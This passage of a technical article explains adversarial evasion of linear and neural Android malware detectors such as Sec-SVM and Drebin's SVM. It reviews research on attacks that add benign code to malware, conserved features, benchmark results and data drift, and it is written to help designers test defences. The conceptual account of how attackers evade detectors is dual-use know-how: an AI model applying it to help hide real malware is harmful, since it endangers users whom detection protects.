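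Demontis and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the features, and that designers need features that are harder to manipulate. They tried a version of Sec-SVM that uses only 10,000 manifest features, because the attacker can't remove these. Its largest weight was also 0.5, but it detected significantly less unmodified malware than the other classifiers. Removing the code features therefore reduced accuracy much more than limiting the weights did.

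### The cost on unmodified malware

The averaged SVMs detected the most unmodified malware, more than 96% at a false-positive rate of 1%. The ordinary SVM and Sec-SVM detected slightly less. The averaged SVMs also detected the most malware from other collections. A designer who looked only at these results would have chosen the averaged SVMs over Sec-SVM.

Melis and colleagues later found a similar trade-off on their two collections of apps. They chose the settings with the highest detection rate at 1% false positives, but when rates were within about a percentage point of each other, they chose the setting with the stronger penalty. On both collections, Sec-SVM detected slightly less unmodified malware than the other four classifiers, but the attacker needed more than 20 additions on average to evade it.

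Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how often attackers modify malware to evade the detector. Suppose an ordinary SVM catches 95% of unmodified malware and 60% of malware with two targeted changes, while a classifier with more even weights catches 94% and 90%. The second classifier catches more malware overall if more than about 3% of malicious apps contain such changes.

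## Limits of flat weights: real files, better attacks and changing data

In the Drebin study, an attacker had to change fifteen features to evade Sec-SVM, but only two to evade an ordinary SVM. But a real attacker edits apps rather than feature vectors, and one piece of added code can add many features at once. If fifteen of those features are useful to the attacker, a single edit may be enough to evade either detector.

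### An attack on working apps

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, tested both detectors with modified apps that still install and start. They collected 152,632 benign and 17,625 malicious Android apps from 2017 and 2018, trained the detectors on a random selection of about two thirds of them, and attacked the malware in the rest. Their attacker knows the weights and adds working code from benign apps without removing anything, so the malware keeps its original functions. One version of the attack stops as soon as the score crosses the boundary, while another continues until the score is well inside the benign range.

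| | SVM | Sec-SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | C = 1 | largest weight 0.25 (0.2 in the paper's appendix) |
| Malware detected before the attack, out of 5,952 | 5,330 (90%) | 4,108 (69%) |
| Apps edited without a software error, simpler attack | 89.5% | 80.4% |
| Apps edited without a software error, ambitious attack | 85% | 73.3% |
| Evasion among the apps edited without an error | 100% | 100% |

The 100% in the last row doesn't distinguish the two detectors, because the attacker could add as many features as he liked. He can then evade any linear detector if the negative weights on the features he can add outweigh the app's score. The detectors can differ only in how many features he has to add to evade them.

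The attacker had to change more features to evade Sec-SVM, over 50 on average, but the edited apps differed much less between the two detectors. Pierazzi and colleagues compared general statistics of these apps with those of benign ones. The statistics were similar for both detectors, though somewhat higher for Sec-SVM, and the vast majority of edited apps stayed within the range that covers 99.7% of benign apps. Inserting the code took less than 100 seconds for most apps and never more than about 33 minutes. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that counting changed features overestimates how robust Sec-SVM is.

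They acknowledge that their comparison of the apps is only qualitative. Benign apps vary so much that an edited app could grow considerably and still look ordinary. The statistics are good evidence that the larger edits wouldn't attract attention, but they don't measure how much more work the attacker had to do.

Sec-SVM seems to have made some difference, since software errors stopped 19.6% of the simpler attacks on it and 10.5% of those on the SVM. This is probably because attacks on Sec-SVM needed longer edits, which gave the editing software more chances to fail. If the stopped attacks count as failures, Sec-SVM still detects 13.5% of all the test malware after the attacks, and the SVM detects 9.4%. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute the errors to bugs in a research prototype, so an attacker with better software could remove this advantage.

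Sec-SVM also missed far more malware before the attack. Part of that loss came from its training software, which found good weights less reliably than the standard SVM software. Both detectors flagged every app with a positive score, but they may have flagged different shares of benign apps. The 90% and 69% therefore don't measure precisely how much flat weights reduce detection.

### Adding up the weights that move together

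Code may need other components to work, and each of these can add a feature of its own. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features. Such features can raise or lower the score, and the attacker usually can't calculate their exact effect in advance.

If an edit adds a set S of features, it lowers the score by

−Σ wⱼ, summed over the features j in S that the app doesn't already have.

This sum replaces the single weight when we count edits instead of features. For example, suppose an app scores 2.4 on each of two detectors, P and Q, and lacks ten features that the attacker can add. P gives one of these features a weight of −2.5 and the other nine −0.25 each, while Q gives all ten −0.5. The table shows what happens if the features come in separate groups of equal size.

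| Features added by one edit | Largest drop per edit, P | Largest drop per edit, Q | Edits to evade P | Edits to evade Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.75 | 1.0 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 |

Flat weights keep their full advantage when the attacker must edit each feature separately, and part of it when each edit changes a small group of features. Against Q, with groups of five, the attacker must still change five features, but a single edit changes all of them. Within a group, he can use the total weight however evenly the designer spreads it, as a dense attacker can across all the features.

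Side effects can also help the defender. If one feature in Q's group of five had a weight of +0.5 instead of −0.5, the edit would lower the score by only 1.5, and the attacker would need a second edit. But an attacker who can choose among many pieces of code will avoid those whose side effects raise the score.

A designer who knows the groups could limit their total weight during training. To keep any addition of the features in S from lowering the score by more than k, the weights must satisfy

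Σ max(0, −wⱼ) ≤ k, summed over the features j in S.

This condition is convex, so SVM training remains a convex problem. With k = 0.5 and groups of five, Q's weights would shrink to −0.1 each, and adding all ten features would lower the score by only 1. The attacker would then fail with these features, but benign apps that depend on them for a low score might trigger false alarms. Sec-SVM limits each weight separately, so the weights in a group can still add up to a large total.

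Real edits add overlapping groups of features, so the greedy rule can miss the best attack. Suppose an app scores 2.9 and six features have a weight of −0.5 each. One edit adds features 1 to 4, a second adds 1, 2 and 5, and a third adds 3, 4 and 6. The greedy rule starts with the first edit because it lowers the score most, and then needs both of the others. But the second and third edits alone add all six features and lower the score to −0.1. Greedy attacks, including the one on Sec-SVM, can therefore overestimate the number of real edits needed for evasion, which doesn't happen when counting changes to independent binary features.

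Tests on feature vectors still provide a one-sided guarantee. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack can succeed only if some permitted change to the feature vector also succeeds, because every edited app has a feature vector. If even the best such change fails, no edit to the app that respects the same restrictions can succeed. But a successful change to the feature vector doesn't prove that a real attack exists, since there may be no working app with those features.

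### Features the attacker has to keep

A designer can rely on features that the attacker can't change without breaking the malware, instead of making him change more features. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) call these conserved features in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, and test the idea on four non-linear SVMs that detect malicious PDF files. Two use binary features of the file's structure, 6,087 in one and 961 in the other. The other two each use 135 features of its metadata and content, which one records as numbers and the other as present or absent.

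Tong and colleagues retrained each detector against simulated changes to its feature vectors, adding the altered vectors to the training data in each round. They then tested the retrained detectors with EvadeML, which alters actual PDF files and uses a sandbox to check whether they still behave maliciously. For comparison, they also retrained detectors directly against EvadeML.

Retraining on feature vectors protected the content-based detectors but not the structure-based ones. When Tong and colleagues repeated the simulated attacks without letting the attacker change conserved features, the structure-based detectors also became robust. The detectors retrained against EvadeML withstood it but were fragile against other attacks on real files. Those retrained on feature vectors with the conserved features fixed withstood all of these attacks, including ones that could defeat the conserved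 features.

Tong and colleagues say that standard statistical selection can't identify the conserved features, and they developed a separate algorithm to find them. Statistical methods select features that separate the classes in unmodified files, whether or not an attacker can change them. Pierazzi and colleagues mention a PDF detector that relied heavily on whether a file contained font objects, which an attacker can easily add. An ℓ1 penalty may similarly keep an easily changed feature that separates the classes well and drop a conserved one that also occurs in many benign files.

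For a linear classifier with binary features, one can calculate how much protection the conserved features give. If the attacker can set every other feature as he likes, the lowest score he can reach is

b + Σ wⱼxⱼ over the conserved features + Σ min(0, wⱼ) over the others.

If this lowest score is positive, evasion is impossible however many edits he makes. In the toy spam filter from the beginning, a spammer advertising a lottery has to keep the word "lottery". The lowest score he can reach is −2.5 + 3.0 − 1.5 = −1.0, so he can evade the filter. If the weight of "meeting" were −0.4 instead of −1.5, the lowest score would be 0.1 and he could never get through.

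That filter would also block every legitimate email that contains "lottery", because no other words could bring the email's score below 0.1. The guarantee is therefore useful only if benign inputs rarely contain the same combination of conserved features.

A related approach uses monotonic classifiers, in which adding features can never lower the score. A linear classifier is monotonic if it has no negative weights, so an attacker who can only add features to detected malware cannot hide it. Pierazzi and colleagues report that such classifiers reduced the detection rate on Windows malware by 13% on average and caused many false alarms. They also ask whether an attacker could still evade these classifiers by starting with a benign app and adding a minimal amount of malicious code.

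### Sec-SVM on newer apps

The 2025 competition that included Drebin's SVM and Sec-SVM tested detectors on both changed feature vectors and changed apps. It was based on a European research network's Robust Android Malware Detection benchmark (ELSA-RAMD). The training data consisted of 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, one in ten of them malicious. The tests used 5,000 benign and 1,250 malicious apps from 2020 to 2022.

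The attacker on feature vectors knew the features and could see the detector's score for any input he tried. The attacker on real apps knew neither the detector nor its features, but his changes had to preserve the app's functions. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues report these detection rates:

| Detector | Benign apps flagged | No attack | Vectors, up to 25 changes | Vectors, up to 100 changes | Real apps, up to 100 features changed |
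|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin's SVM (linear) | 0.36% | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |
| SVM-CB (linear) | 0.82% | 75.4% | 4.2% | 2.3% | 4.9% |
| Sec-SVM (linear) | 0.44% | 75.4% | 15.0% | 5.4% | 11.7% |
| C-PCT (neural network) | 0.40% | 59.6% | 4.6% | 0.2% | 35.8% |
| DeepTrust (neural networks) | 0.98% | 78.3% | 43.3% | 19.9% | 77.7% |

SVM-CB limits only the weights of features that are unstable over time. C-PCT trains a classifier on apps in sequence and is designed to preserve the correct decisions of the classifier's earlier versions.

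Sec-SVM's flatter weights still helped when the attacker had to produce real apps. It caught three times as much of the altered malware as Drebin's SVM did, and its detection rate on unmodified malware was only two percentage points lower. But almost nine in ten altered apps got past it, even though this attacker knew nothing about its weights.

The ranking also depended on the kind of test. With 100 changes to the feature vector, Sec-SVM caught far more malware than C-PCT, but against edits to real apps, C-PCT caught three times as much as Sec-SVM. A designer who tested only on feature vectors would have chosen Sec-SVM, the weaker of the two against those edits.

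Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues also tested a small neural network without any defence. It flagged 0.38% of benign apps and caught 15.3% of malware after 25 changes to the vector, almost exactly the same as Sec-SVM. Flat weights may have provided no more protection than a non-linear score does, or the attack may have worked less well on the network. Against a linear detector, the change in the score after a single addition reveals that feature's weight, but in a network the effect of one feature depends on the others.

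The same doubt applies more strongly to DeepTrust, which won the feature-vector part. It runs an app through two neural networks in a fixed order and uses the result from the first one that meets a set condition. Its developers say this hinders an attacker who refines his changes step by step, because he can't tell which network produced the score. An attacker who knew both networks could attack them together and might need far fewer changes.

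DeepTrust's false alarm rate was also close to the 1% limit and more than twice Sec-SVM's, which would by itself raise its detection rate under attack. Its result on real apps comes from its developers, who didn't officially compete in that part.

### Better attacks on neural networks

*Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* shows how much a stronger attack can change how robust a detector appears. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi tested eight neural-network detectors on Drebin features from 23,196 apps, about half of them malicious, dating from 2011 to 2018. They tested no linear detectors, so the results don't cover Sec-SVM, and they changed only feature vectors.

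The strongest of the eight, PAD-SMA, combines adversarial training with a second network for detecting manipulated inputs. In an earlier evaluation, 15 attacks each succeeded against it in less than 17% of cases, even with no limit on the number of changes. The new attack, which uses knowledge of both networks, succeeded in 36% of cases with about ten changes, 90% with up to 50 and 95% with no limit.

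Much of the difference came from how attacks handle binary features. Many attacks on neural networks treat the features as continuous and round the result to 0 or 1 at the end. Rounding can undo the evasion, which makes the detector look safer than it is. One established attack on an undefended network succeeded in 49% of cases with the better of two common rounding methods. It succeeded in 100% with a method that rounds the largest changes first and stops once the input evades the detector.

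The greedy attack in the Drebin study doesn't have this problem, so a better search under the same rules wouldn't lower its counts, although edits that change several features at once could lower them.

### When the apps change

A detector's weights stay the same until someone retrains it, while both benign apps and malware keep changing. This change, known as data drift, can make evasion easier even if the attack doesn't improve. Suppose a malicious app scores 2.4 on detector Q, so the attacker needs five single-feature additions. A newer version of the app replaces two features that each had a weight of +0.5 with two that didn't exist when the designer trained Q and so have no weight. The score drops to 1.4, so the attacker needs only three additions.

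Concentrated weights can make this worse. If the new version loses a feature with a weight of +2.5, its score is negative before the attacker does anything. Flat weights may therefore hold up better as the data changes, for the same reason they withstand missing features.

The competition's results don't support that expectation. In a part without attacks, the organisers took detectors trained on the apps from 2017 to 2019 and tested them on four sets of 25,000 apps from 2020 to 2022. They summarised each detector's four F1 scores in a single number. Drebin's SVM came first with 0.793, ahead of DeepTrust with 0.782, Sec-SVM with 0.771 and the two SVM-CB versions with 0.760 and 0.759.

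Sec-SVM may have started with a lower F1 score, since it also caught slightly less unmodified malware in the other parts. If so, its score could have declined more slowly than the SVM's and still been lower on average. SVM-CB's result is more surprising because its limits apply to the features that are least stable over time.

Pierazzi and colleagues deliberately excluded drift from their experiment by dividing the apps into training and test data at random, regardless of date. Otherwise, they couldn't have told whether an app evaded the detector because of the attack or because malware had naturally evolved. Their results therefore apply to a detector whose training data are always up to date. They note that the relationship between drift and evasion attacks is still unknown.

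Retraining on recent apps can restore the scores, but it also changes the weights, so the designer needs to measure again how hard the classifier is to evade after each retraining.

### Checking a measured gain

If a new detector takes five times as many feature changes to evade as the old one, the designer should first check how many real edits each takes to evade. The designer can use successive versions of ordinary apps to find which features tend to appear together. For each detector, the designer can then add up the weights in each of these groups and count how many groups the attacker needs. If the ratio falls from five to about one, as it did for P and Q with groups of five, the new detector takes more feature changes to evade but about the same number of real edits.

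The designer should match the detectors' false-alarm rates and count the malware each detector missed before the attack. Attack success rates that cover only the detected malware can hide a large loss, such as the 31% of malware that Sec-SVM missed in the experiment by Pierazzi and colleagues. The designer should also count failed edits separately, because a gain in robustness that comes from software errors may disappear with the next version of the attacker's tools.

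The attack also has to be strong enough. For overlapping groups, the designer can compare the greedy result with an exhaustive search on a few apps. If the other detector is a neural network, the designer needs to try several attacks, and at least one should have no limit on the number of changes. If many apps are still detected even then, the designer needs to find out whether conserved features protect them or the attack has failed.

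If the designer trained the detector against one attack, the test should include others, because the PDF detectors retrained against EvadeML were fragile against attacks left out of their training. Testing on apps newer than the training data shows whether the gain lasts as the data changes.

Sec-SVM's advantage over Drebin's SVM in the competition passes several of these checks, since it appeared on real apps and on malware newer than the training data, with similar false-alarm rates. But the advantage is small. Sec-SVM caught 7.9 percentage points more of the altered apps and 1.9 points less of the unmodified malware, so it catches more malware overall only if attackers have altered at least a fifth of the malicious apps it receives.
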